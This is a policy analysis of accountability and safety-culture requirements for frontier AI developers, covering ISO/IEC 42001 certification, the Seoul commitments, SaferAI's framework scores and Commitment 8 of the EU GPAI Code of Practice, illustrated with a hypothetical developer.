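It is unclear whether OpenAI holds ISO/IEC 42001 certification. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, shows which products its security and privacy audits cover. It does not list ISO/IEC 42001 among the frameworks, but this does not prove that the company has no certificate. The introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* names four other ISO standards, yet StackPosture's *OpenAI*, an entry in a third-party tracker, recorded an ISO/IEC 42001 certification on the same portal in June 2026.

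| Developer | Certificate | What its public pages name | Training and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, announced January 2025 | Commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API | Not stated |
| Google | Yes, announced December 2024 | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace, the Gemini app | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Unclear | No products under this standard | Not stated |

Public descriptions of the certifications focus on products and do not show whether an auditor has ever interviewed the people who train the models or decide when to release them. The certificates might show this. Anthropic offers its certificate through its Trust Center, and Google refers readers to an international database. Both companies gained certification before ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which introduced the rule that auditors need AI experience.

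### Does a certificate show a good culture?

Anthropic called its certificate "independent validation" that it had a comprehensive framework for managing risk, which fairly describes what certification is for. The case for the much bigger claim that a certificate shows a good safety culture is weak.

Culture appears in a note rather than in the "shall" clauses that auditors test. The company seeking certification also proposes the scope, pays the certifier and can switch to another. Certifiers have safeguards against this commercial pressure. Schellman's *ISO Business Policy*, for example, describes an independent committee that protects the firm's impartiality. But a certifier that often refuses certificates will probably still have fewer clients.

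Some people in the certification business make only modest claims about what certificates mean. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* for Google, which covers a different standard on quality management, includes a disclaimer that it does not express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization". ISO27001security, a website about the sister standard on information security, describes certification auditors as having "only a passing interest" in a client's actual risks and controls. That is one commentator's view of another scheme, but the AI scheme follows the same general rules.

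The public also learns very little, because the audit report is confidential. Anyone can ask a certifier whether a company's certificate is valid and what it covers, but a customer can't distinguish a developer with a spotless audit from one with a dozen minor nonconformities. A certifier can't fine a developer or stop a release. It can take legal action if a company misuses the certification mark, but its sanction for a bad management system is to withdraw the certificate. Losing the certificate could be expensive if business customers require one in their contracts, but it would hardly matter to a research department outside the certificate's scope.

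The best argument for certification is that it is a big improvement on the British guidance, which nobody could enforce, in defining what counts as a breach and who can obtain the evidence. An ISO auditor can show that a company held no internal audit or kept no training records. The certifier also requires clients to give access to the processes, records and staff within the scope, and auditors return every year.

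Certification could do more for culture than the standard's text suggests, because auditors check in stage 2 whether a company follows its own policies. For example, if a developer's management system required a named executive to answer every safety concern within ten days and the board to see an anonymous staff survey each year, auditors could check whether both happened. A developer could also include the governance commitments from its safety framework. But these additions would be voluntary, and the companies with the worst cultures are the least likely to make them.

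A certificate is therefore decent evidence that a company has certain structures within the stated scope, but weak evidence that people there feel able to challenge a decision.

### The EU AI Act and the separate European standard

The EU AI Act does not require companies to follow ISO/IEC 42001, and certification does not prove compliance with the Act. The general certification rules include a note that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit". Europe has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, and iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) lists the Slovenian edition. Adoption alone does not give companies a presumption of conformity with the Act. The European Commission must also cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal for that purpose.

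The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been preparing a separate quality management standard, prEN 18286, to fill that role. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have a quality management system. The system must include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. This culture provision is close to clause 5.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 and, like that clause, covers who does what but not whether staff can object.

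Europe needs a separate standard because ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act have different purposes. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company identifies the risks that help or hinder its own AI objectives and sets its own criteria for which are acceptable. It must consider the consequences for individuals and societies, but it decides how much weight to give them. The Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a provider cannot opt out of these because they don't match its objectives. The Act also regulates each high-risk system a provider puts on the market, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the organisation, not its products.

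The new standard will apply to only some of frontier AI developers' work. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes companies that provide a general-purpose model from companies that build it into a finished system, and points out that one large company may do both. A developer that sells its own recruitment software would need a quality management system for that software. Its work on dangerous abilities in the underlying model falls under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which the EU Code addresses. The developer could reuse its ISO/IEC 42001 training records, role descriptions and internal audits in both cases, but it would still have to show that they meet the legal requirements.

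## 2024: the Seoul accountability pledge and what companies wrote under it

On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The commitments apply to both developing and deploying frontier models, whereas an ISO certificate may leave out a developer's research department.

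The pledge contains eight voluntary commitments. Under the first five, a company assesses its models' risks, sets thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explains how it will stay below them, and promises not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if it can't. Commitment VI is the only one about how the company itself should run. Commitments VII and VIII are about openness to outsiders.

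### What Commitment VI asks for

Under Commitment VI, companies pledge to adhere to the first five commitments, including by "developing and continuously reviewing internal accountability and governance frameworks" and by "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text.

The Seoul pledge is firmer than the British guidance of 2023 because companies say what they "will" do. It is also vaguer, because it omits the British examples of board sign-off and named individuals. The most useful word is probably "resources", since a risk officer without staff or computing power can't run the tests they are responsible for. But the pledge doesn't define "sufficient", so a developer with two safety testers and one with two hundred could both claim to comply.

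The commitments contain nothing on staff training, employees who challenge a decision, or protection for those who report a problem. Like the British guidance, they mention insiders only as a security threat.

Under Commitment VII, companies also promised to be open about how they carry out Commitment VI, which covers governance. They may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Under Commitment VIII, they explain "how, if at all," outsiders help assess whether they follow their own frameworks, so a company that involves no outsiders could comply by saying so.

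The commitments name no body to check compliance. Tech Monitor reported that Yoshua Bengio, chair of the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed them as an important step but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

### Who signed and who published

The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. The UK government had added more names by 7 February 2025. The additions appear to be 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA, which are not on the original list but which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* counts as signatories.

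That study is the best evidence of what companies wrote under the pledge. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, released it in December 2025 and later revised it. They found published frameworks from twelve signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six others had promised a framework but not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung are on neither list.

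It is debatable whether all twelve kept their promise to write frameworks "focused on severe risks". Cohere's framework sets aside risks such as nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because the research on them is immature, and focuses on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular domains and do not focus solely on catastrophes. Nobody had the job of deciding whether Cohere's framework met the commitment.

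### The Chinese commitments

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul, although the organizers of the commitments had approached others, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which belongs to a Chinese think tank, released a separate set of safety commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that 17 major Chinese companies signed them and that such promises largely mirror those made elsewhere. The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent.

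The Chinese commitments encourage companies to set up AI safety and risk management teams, according to the summary in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). It is easier to check whether a company has such a team than whether it has an "accountability framework", but a safety team may have no power to delay anything.

None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a framework when SaferAI did its study. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed the commitments, had not published one either.

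### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

SaferAI's researchers scored each of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from earlier work that adapts risk management from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking to frontier AI.

Each score is one of seven percentages. A framework gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for limited information, 50% for a decent account with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail, 90% for excellent treatment, and 100% for exemplary treatment. Saying that a company "will" do something earns a higher score than saying it "may consider" doing so. One researcher made the first assessment of the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. The team published the quotations and reasoning behind each score so readers can check them.

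Governance makes up a quarter of the overall score, and culture makes up a tenth of governance, so culture is worth only 2.5% of the total. Amazon, for example, scored 0% on two of the three culture criteria. Exemplary passages on both would have raised its governance score by about 7 percentage points and its overall score by less than 2.

### What the companies wrote about governance

The median score for governance was 20%. Cohere scored lowest, at 7%, and Anthropic highest, at 49%. A company that matched the best score on every governance criterion would get 75%.

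The gap between 20% and 75% is the widest in the study. For risk analysis and evaluation, the median was 17% and the best combined score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from banks and nuclear operators, whereas some methods for analysing frontier AI risks may not exist yet. This seems right, since appointing a risk officer requires no new science.

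Most companies did describe how they decide whether to release a model, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for this. They were much less clear about the "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" in Commitment VI:

- **Ownership of risks:** Microsoft delegates authority over risk to designated senior executives and scored 75%. Seven companies scored 10% or less.
- **A senior risk officer:** Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include making sure that the policy gets enough resources. Eight companies scored 0%.
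- **Power to challenge management:** OpenAI was among the leaders with 50%. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews risks and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it.
- **Internal audit:** Microsoft came first with 50%, and seven companies scored 0%.
- **Board oversight:** OpenAI and Naver scored 90%, as both give a board committee a role. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by management. No other company scored above 25%.

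A company with a low score may still have kept Commitment VI, since it could have assigned every role internally and left this out of its framework. But under Commitment VII, companies also promised public transparency about governance, and many frameworks provide very little.

### Three culture criteria

SaferAI scored culture under three headings: the tone that leaders set, risk culture, and whether staff can speak up.

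| Company | Governance overall | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speaking up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| G42 | 38% | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 25% | 75% | 10% |
| Amazon | 21% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 18% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Meta | 15% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
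| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Magic | 10% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 7% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

**Tone from the top** is scored on how clearly a framework's language shows that the company is strongly committed to managing risk. The highest score was 50%. xAI reached it partly by writing that it "seriously considers safety and security" and by describing how its models could help someone build weapons. Amazon reached it by taking responsibility for mitigating the risks of its technology. Meta committed to advancing the state of the art and releasing models responsibly, but got 10% because it did not specify the risks or how it would manage them.

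This criterion measures the tone of a document that a communications department may have written. The reviewers recognised this problem and wrote that xAI could score higher by explaining how senior managers consistently signal in day-to-day work that risks matter as well as benefits.

**Risk culture.** The reviewers looked for a commitment to build a strong risk culture, or for things that contribute to one, such as risk training and safety drills. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower. NVIDIA scored 75% for its line about risk-aware practices in daily work and its descriptions of continuing training, regular safety drills, and interviews with engineering teams that can reveal early warning signs. These interviews could be valuable if engineers trust the interviewers.

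The two scores of 50% look generous. Anthropic earned its score for compulsory information security training, which teaches staff to protect the model from theft but not to question whether the company should release it. xAI earned its score for a survey of what employees expect to happen in AI, such as gains in capabilities and benchmark results. The survey does not cover whether they feel able to report a problem, and xAI lists it among information it "may publish".

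**Speaking up.** The criterion asks for clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to a culture in which staff report non-compliance. Companies' answers varied more here than on either of the others. Anthropic scored 90% because it promised:

- an anonymous way to tell the Responsible Scaling Officer about possible breaches of the policy
- a policy to protect those who report from retaliation
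- a route to the board for reports about the officer's own conduct
- no non-disparagement agreements that could discourage staff, former staff or job candidates from raising safety concerns publicly

The route to the board matters because a report may concern the person who would otherwise receive it. Anthropic's 2023 policy postponed the anonymous channel until the company reached ASL-3, but the 2025 wording that SaferAI quotes has no such condition.

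G42 also scored 90%, for anonymous reporting and a promise to address reports promptly. Microsoft got 75% for accepting concerns about its framework through its existing channels, which offer anonymity and protection from retaliation. xAI got 75% for similar protections and for letting employees report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. OpenAI got 25% because it mentioned a whistleblower policy but made no commitment against retaliation in its framework. NVIDIA got 10% for "consistent communication channels with employees", with no mention of protection for people who use them.

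The other six companies scored 0%. Many are large firms that very likely have general whistleblowing policies, so the scores show only that their frameworks do not connect such policies to frontier AI. This is still a gap, because an engineer who thinks the company has ignored one of its own thresholds may not know whether the ethics hotline covers that concern.

NVIDIA scored highest on risk culture and nearly lowest on speaking up, while G42 did the reverse. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would get 72% for culture. It could easily do this by copying a few paragraphs from its competitors, but that alone would not change anything for its staff.

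### How much the scores tell us

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored documents rather than conduct. They cite xAI as an example of poor follow-through because it committed in its framework to sharing test results, but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. xAI's culture score in SaferAI's table is 58%, the second highest of the twelve companies.

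Google DeepMind has the opposite problem. It scored 12% for governance partly because its current framework no longer names the council of senior leaders the company described in 2023, although the council may still meet every week.

The researchers also checked whether a process exists on paper, not how good it is. For example, a company could score highly for outside audits and then choose auditors who lack expertise or independence.

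Their benchmark comes from other industries. They call it aspirational and accept that it exceeds current practice at AI companies. A high standard is reasonable for a technology that might cause catastrophes, but this one favours companies that organise themselves like banks. For example, the criteria call for a senior risk officer who oversees risk management without owning the risks. A small laboratory might manage well without such an officer if its researchers could stop a launch themselves.

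The individual scores are also less exact than they look. The study's text reports eight companies at 10% or lower on speaking up, but its table shows seven. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, and G42 came third overall. Companies further from the frontier may also find it easier to publish ambitious commitments because they face less pressure to carry them out.

These points do not fully excuse the low scores. A published framework is meant to let outsiders know what a company will do. If the framework omits who can object to a launch, outsiders do not know, even if the company's internal safety culture is healthy.

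### How companies rewrote their promises

The Seoul commitments allow companies to change their approach if they publicly explain what they changed and why. SaferAI's researchers followed two companies that revised their frameworks during the study.

xAI's February 2025 version, which was a draft, said what the company "would" do. The final version, from August, said what it "may" do. In February xAI committed to having outside testers try to break its safeguards. In August it said that it "may" give vetted testers unredacted copies of its publications, which is not a commitment to testing at all. In February it undertook to notify law enforcement "immediately" of an imminent threat. By August it would do so if it decided that this was warranted. xAI could fairly say that a draft is not a promise, but it was the draft that the company had to show around the time of the Seoul deadline.

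The August version also contains one of the few explicit references to safety culture in these frameworks. After a serious event, xAI "may" review whether changes to factors such as safety culture could have prevented it. The August version still uses "will" in its promise to let staff report breaches anonymously.

The second version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that might review its decisions. The third version, from September 2025, refers only to the "appropriate governance function". Because that function is unnamed, nobody can check whether it reviewed a model, whereas an employee or journalist could have asked about a named council. The new version also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models.

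In both cases the researchers found no clear justification for the weaker wording. Google DeepMind had announced its new version under the title "Strengthening our frontier safety framework". The company may well have kept or even improved its internal practices while simplifying the public text, but outsiders can't tell without a list of the changes and the reasons for them.

Anthropic has explained some changes to its safety policy better than others. In May 2025, a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, which required ASL-3 security, it narrowed the kinds of insider that this level of security had to withstand. SaferAI marked Anthropic down for not justifying the change. In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. This was a much bigger retreat, but Anthropic published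 extensive reasoning for it.

Version 3 therefore follows the Seoul rule on explaining changes, but fits poorly with the substance of the pledge. At Seoul, Anthropic agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, with no exception for cases where a competitor goes first. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the commitments allowed for approaches to evolve, and that one company's pause achieves little if the others carry on. That may be a good argument for version 3, but it also shows how little the original promise guaranteed. SaferAI scored version 2.2, so Anthropic's first place does not reflect the new policy.

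### Scores from 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that even the leaders in safety practice were retreating from earlier commitments while publicly calling for a pause. The institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on public evidence and information the companies supply.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that none of the nine companies graded did better than a C+. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek and Mistral.

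MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* lists the index's six categories, which include governance and accountability but also current harms and information sharing, so the index is not a measure of culture. Still, compared with SaferAI's results, Google DeepMind does far better and xAI far worse when reviewers look beyond the companies' frameworks. We would expect this if the wording of a framework is a poor guide to the company behind it.

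### Could anyone enforce Commitment VI?

Commitment VI applies to about twenty companies, and they risk only their reputations if they break it. DeepSeek, which builds some of the best-known Chinese models, is not one of them.

A company that had assigned nobody to manage severe risks would clearly be in breach. Otherwise, a breach would be very hard to show, because the text does not define "sufficient resources" or specify how often a company must review its governance to do so "continuously". The drafters could have partly fixed this by requiring each company to name the person responsible and publish the size of that person's team.

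The company also holds nearly all the evidence. The signatories agreed to share more detailed information with trusted parties, including their own governments, but only "as appropriate", and no government gained the power to demand it. The commitments also do not protect an employee who reveals that a safety team has lost its staff or computing power.

The publication deadline is a fairly good test of whether companies face consequences for breaking the commitments, because anyone can see whether a framework exists. Six companies had not published one by the time of SaferAI's study, and the commitments set no penalty. If a company that misses a public deadline faces little more than a mention in a footnote and perhaps a poor grade, it will face even less for neglecting an internal review that nobody can see.

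American state laws have since begun to penalize large developers for breaking the frameworks they publish. This makes a firm promise more useful to the public, but it also gives company lawyers a good reason to replace "will" with "may".

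## 2024 to 2025: how the EU Code came to allocate responsibility for risk

The Seoul pledge left companies to decide which roles to assign and how many resources to provide. The EU Code is more specific. In Commitment 8, signatories promise to define who manages systemic risk at every level of the company (Measure 8.1), to give those people appropriate resources (Measure 8.2) and to promote a healthy risk culture (Measure 8.3).

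The commitment rests on Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify who inside the company should do this. Following the Code is one way for providers to demonstrate compliance, although the Code binds only the companies that sign it, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out.

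### Who wrote the Code

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, appointed thirteen outside experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code. In the opening statement of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they wrote that the AI Office had selected them for expertise, experience and independence, including a lack of financial interests, and for gender and geographic diversity.

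The experts led four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright; systemic risk assessment; technical safeguards; and governance. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the governance group, with Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung as vice-chairs.

Hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society took part. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and the surveys on the first and second drafts drew 354 and 336. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a law firm's guide, dates the drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text to 10 July 2025. The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May, so the Code was almost ten weeks late. Companies had just over three weeks to read it before their obligations began to apply on 2 August.

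The chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the safety chapter. If so, it is reasonable to ask those providers for board committees and internal auditors, which would be a heavy burden on a typical start-up.

### How the commitment changed from draft to draft

The Code's first draft covered what became Commitment 8 in only a few lines. Signatories would allocate responsibility and resources for systemic risk at executive and board level, for instance by setting up a risk committee. The chairs asked readers whether the requirement should vary with company size.

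| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board oversight | Board-level responsibility, for example a risk committee | Specific people, for example a risk or audit committee | A board committee | A board committee or other independent bodies |
| Executive who monitors risk | No mention | A Chief Risk Officer with a well-staffed department | An executive who does not run research or product, with a central risk function | At least one executive who does not run research or product |
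| Internal audit | No mention | Reports directly to the board members who oversee risk | Independent of the executives and follows industry best practice | Internal audit "or equivalent" |
| Risk culture | No mention | Encouraged | Required | Required |
| Status of the details | Examples | Potential performance indicators | One of two ways to earn a presumption | The only way to earn the presumption |

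(The entries describe larger companies, since the drafts from December 2024 onwards had lighter versions for small ones.)

Most of the provisions allocating responsibility for risk first appeared in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The chairs wrote that stakeholders had suggested internal audit and a healthy risk culture. The chairs also proposed that the board members who oversee risk should see at least everything the company documents for regulators. This would have prevented a company from telling regulators more than it told its board, but the third draft dropped the proposal from the commitment.

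The Chief Risk Officer and the internal auditors appeared in a list of "potential key performance indicators". Some stakeholders took these indicators to be compulsory and complained that the commitment was too prescriptive. Stakeholders also often asked the chairs to specify which existing standards a company could use to demonstrate compliance.

The chairs tried to satisfy both groups in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They dropped the indicators and let companies either follow any one of four documents or meet four detailed conditions. The documents were two ISO standards on risk management, the second part of NIST's Govern function, and the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA).

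Industry still wanted the Code to require less. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called some of the draft's provisions "overly complex, inflexible" and said some went beyond the AI Act. It argued they would use up limited risk management resources without clearly adding value. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wanted the Code to reflect the interests of people who use AI or are subject to it. Its director, Gaia Marcus, compared the Code to safety standards for car engines, because thousands of applications run on the same few models.

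The final text is shorter, with 10 safety and security commitments compared with the 16 that the European Commission counted in the third draft. A separate commitment not to retaliate against staff who inform the authorities became an example under Measure 8.3. The chairs also loosened several of the four conditions. Internal auditors no longer have to be organisationally independent of the executives, and their work only has to be "appropriate", whereas the third draft required industry best practice.

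But the final text also removed the option of following an existing standard, which probably matters more than all the loosening. Under the third draft, following NIST would have been enough for the presumption, even though a company could have the clear roles NIST asks for while its head of research checked their own work. Under a recital of the final Code, signatories still "may be able to rely on international standards", but only as far as those standards cover the Code's requirements.

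### Who signed and who refused

According to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing by 30 July 2025, and Meta refused to sign. Amazon also signed. xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter, which contains Commitment 8, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta still has to comply with Article 55, but it can organise its risk management differently from the Code if it can show that its approach meets the law.

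### The three lines model

The four responsibilities in Measure 8.1 come from the three lines model, which NIST's playbook also suggests and which banks and public bodies have used for years. In the first line, managers own the risks their work creates. In the second, a risk department advises the managers and checks their work. In the third, internal audit examines the work of the first two lines and reports to the board.

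Ireland's National Treasury Management Agency (NTMA), which manages the country's public debt, divides responsibility for risk this way. In its *Risk Management*, business areas are primarily responsible for identifying, measuring and controlling risks day to day, and internal audit provides independent assurance that the system is sound.

The three lines model had reached AI policy before the Code. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) assigned the model's roles within an AI company. At the lowest level, research leads would be responsible for risk in a medium-sized laboratory, and managers of individual AI products in a large technology company. Senior executives for product development would have ultimate responsibility. A Chief Risk Officer would report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022),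 published the same month, suggested adding a passage on organisation, compatible with the three lines model, to the Act's risk management article for high-risk systems. The Code does something similar for general-purpose AI models.

The second and third drafts named the IIA's model. The final text does not name it but uses the same structure, with the board at the top.

### What Measure 8.1 requires

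The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code, contains the final wording. Signatories must clearly define four responsibilities. The third column below shows who holds each one in a company that meets the conditions for the presumption.

| Responsibility | What the person or body does | Who holds it | Equivalent in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|---|
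| Oversight | Supervises how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk | A committee of the board, or one or more other independent bodies | The board |
| Ownership | Manages the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product, and the managers under them | First line |
| Support and monitoring | Helps the owners, checks on them and conducts risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run research or product | Second line |
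| Assurance | Tells the overseers whether the company's risk management is adequate | For example a chief audit executive, backed by internal audit or an equivalent | Third line |

Signatories must allocate these responsibilities, as suits their structure, across five levels:

1. the management body in its supervisory function, or another suitable independent body
2. the management body in its executive function
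3. the relevant operational teams
4. internal assurance providers, such as internal auditors, "if available"
5. external assurance providers, such as outside auditors, "if available"

The term "management body" covers both the people who run a company and the people who oversee them, because national laws divide these roles differently. Large German companies have two separate boards, while elsewhere a single board often does both jobs. The phrase "another suitable independent body" helps developers with unusual structures. It might cover Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust if Anthropic gave the trust that task and enough information to perform it.

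A signatory that meets all four conditions in the table, "as appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models", is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1, though it could still be in breach of other measures. A signatory that misses a condition can still comply with Measure 8.1 if it persuades the AI Office that its own arrangement is clear and suitable.

The most demanding condition is that the executive who monitors risk must not also be responsible for "core business activities that may produce systemic risk", such as research and product development. Suppose a test gives ambiguous evidence that a new model might help a novice make a pathogen. A head of research who has promised the model to customers by June has a strong incentive to play down the result. An executive who isn't responsible for the launch is more likely to ask for another test.

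The Code still makes the head of research an owner of the risk. This makes sense because only the people who build a model can make it safer, and researchers could treat the risk as someone else's problem if it belonged entirely to a safety department.

Under this condition, a monitoring executive could be fully separate from research and still be overruled in every disagreement with it. The condition does not give the executive a veto over a launch, protect their pay and job if they object, or specify the reporting line to the board that *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* recommended.

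The Code sets simpler conditions for companies within the EU's size limits for small and mid-cap firms. One board member may take primary responsibility for oversight, and the board can provide assurance by periodically reviewing the company's risk management. At least one executive must monitor risk, but the sentence for smaller firms does not repeat the rule that this executive cannot also run research or product.

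### An invented company takes the test

Brackwater AI, a hypothetical developer, has 900 employees, too many to qualify for the simpler conditions. Its head of research chairs the safety committee, which assesses risks and advises on launches. No other executive sits on the committee. The board's audit committee reviews only the accounts, and the company has no internal audit function.

Brackwater fails on oversight. Its safety committee is not a committee of the board, and it is hardly independent because its chair runs research. The company could fix this quickly by adding systemic risk to the audit committee's duties, although that committee's members might need much longer to learn enough about AI to be useful.

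Brackwater can meet the Code's requirement on risk ownership because its head of research is an executive who runs an activity that produces the risk. It must also show that managers below this level have their own responsibilities, for example that the leader of the biology team answers for biological risks.

Brackwater fails on support and monitoring because the only executive who does this job also runs research. Saying that the whole committee does the monitoring would not meet the condition, which refers to an executive. Brackwater needs to give the chair to someone else, such as a vice president for safety with no research or product duties. The head of research could probably remain an ordinary member.

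It also fails on assurance, because nobody tells the board whether the risk assessments are any good. Brackwater could create a small audit team or find an equivalent, such as a reviewer who answers to the audit committee and took no part in the assessments.

Brackwater therefore meets one of the four conditions and loses the presumption. It could still argue that it has "clearly defined" responsibilities, since every employee knows that the head of research does both jobs, but this argument is weak. In the recitals, signatories agreed to interpret every measure in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and having the owner of a risk also monitor it does not serve that aim well.

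The AI Office could discover most of these problems from signatories' documents. Under Measure 1.1, each signatory must describe in its Safety and Security Framework how it allocates responsibility. Under Measure 10.1, it must keep track of its key decisions on systemic risk and provide the information on request. This is a big improvement on the Seoul commitments, which gave officials no such access. But the AI Office will not learn from these documents whether the new vice president ever prevails in a disagreement.

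### Measure 8.2 and the word "appropriate"

The new vice president will also need staff, money and computers. Under Measure 8.2, signatories must ensure that their management bodies oversee the allocation of resources "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". The Code lists four kinds:

- human resources, such as people who can design and run tests
- financial resources, for example to hire outside experts
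- access to information and knowledge, which could include training plans and unfavourable results
- computational resources, since a serious test of a large model can occupy many chips for weeks

The duty to oversee is fairly easy to check. If the minutes show that the board has never discussed the safety team's budget, the company will struggle to demonstrate oversight. Judging whether the budget is appropriate is much harder.

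In the Code's glossary, "appropriate" means "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practices, the state of the art or something better. "Best practice" means what providers accept as the best way to do this. If every developer gives its safety testers too little computing power, a company could cite its competitors to argue that it meets best practice. The AI Office could answer that the resources must still achieve their purpose.

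In the second draft, the chairs suggested numerical targets for safety work. Engineers would spend 75% as many hours drawing out a model's abilities in tests for the most serious risks as they spent on the company's largest non-safety project, and 33% as many for lesser risks. Larger companies would also devote 10% of research hours to exploratory safety research.

The third draft contained none of these targets. The chairs decided that counting engineering hours did not suit the size and structure of many providers, and would not be sufficient. They also thought companies could game the 10% target, which seems right, since a company could reach it by relabelling some of its ordinary research as safety work. The third draft instead gave a more modest indication that 20 business days would be enough for most evaluations.

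A regulator might do better to compare what the safety team asked for with what it got. Suppose Brackwater's vice president asks for twelve evaluators and 20 days of testing, but gets four evaluators and five days because the next training run needs the chips. If the team then abandons half its tests, the AI Office has good evidence that the resources were not appropriate, and it doesn't have to decide what the ideal amount was. The method works less well if the vice president asks for only four evaluators for fear of losing the job.

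When the chairs published the final text, they recommended increasing the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the staff implementing the whole Act to 200. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and request corrective measures. But Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers still partly define what compliance and safety mean, and do not have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. What counts as "appropriate" resources for testing depends heavily on when the provider chooses to stop.

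### The Commission's study of Commitment 8

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how to interpret the Code's provisions on responsibility for risk. It came out on 28 October, more than 15 months after the Code and almost three months after enforcement began. The EU's publications catalogue credits it to the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy, which includes the AI Office.

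The study addresses how to interpret Commitment 8 and what providers should prioritise when they implement it. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, on the grounds that the need for clarification is greatest there. Although Measure 8.1 is the only one of the three measures with detailed conditions, the detail raises further questions. For example, the word "appropriate" appears four times in Measure 8.1.

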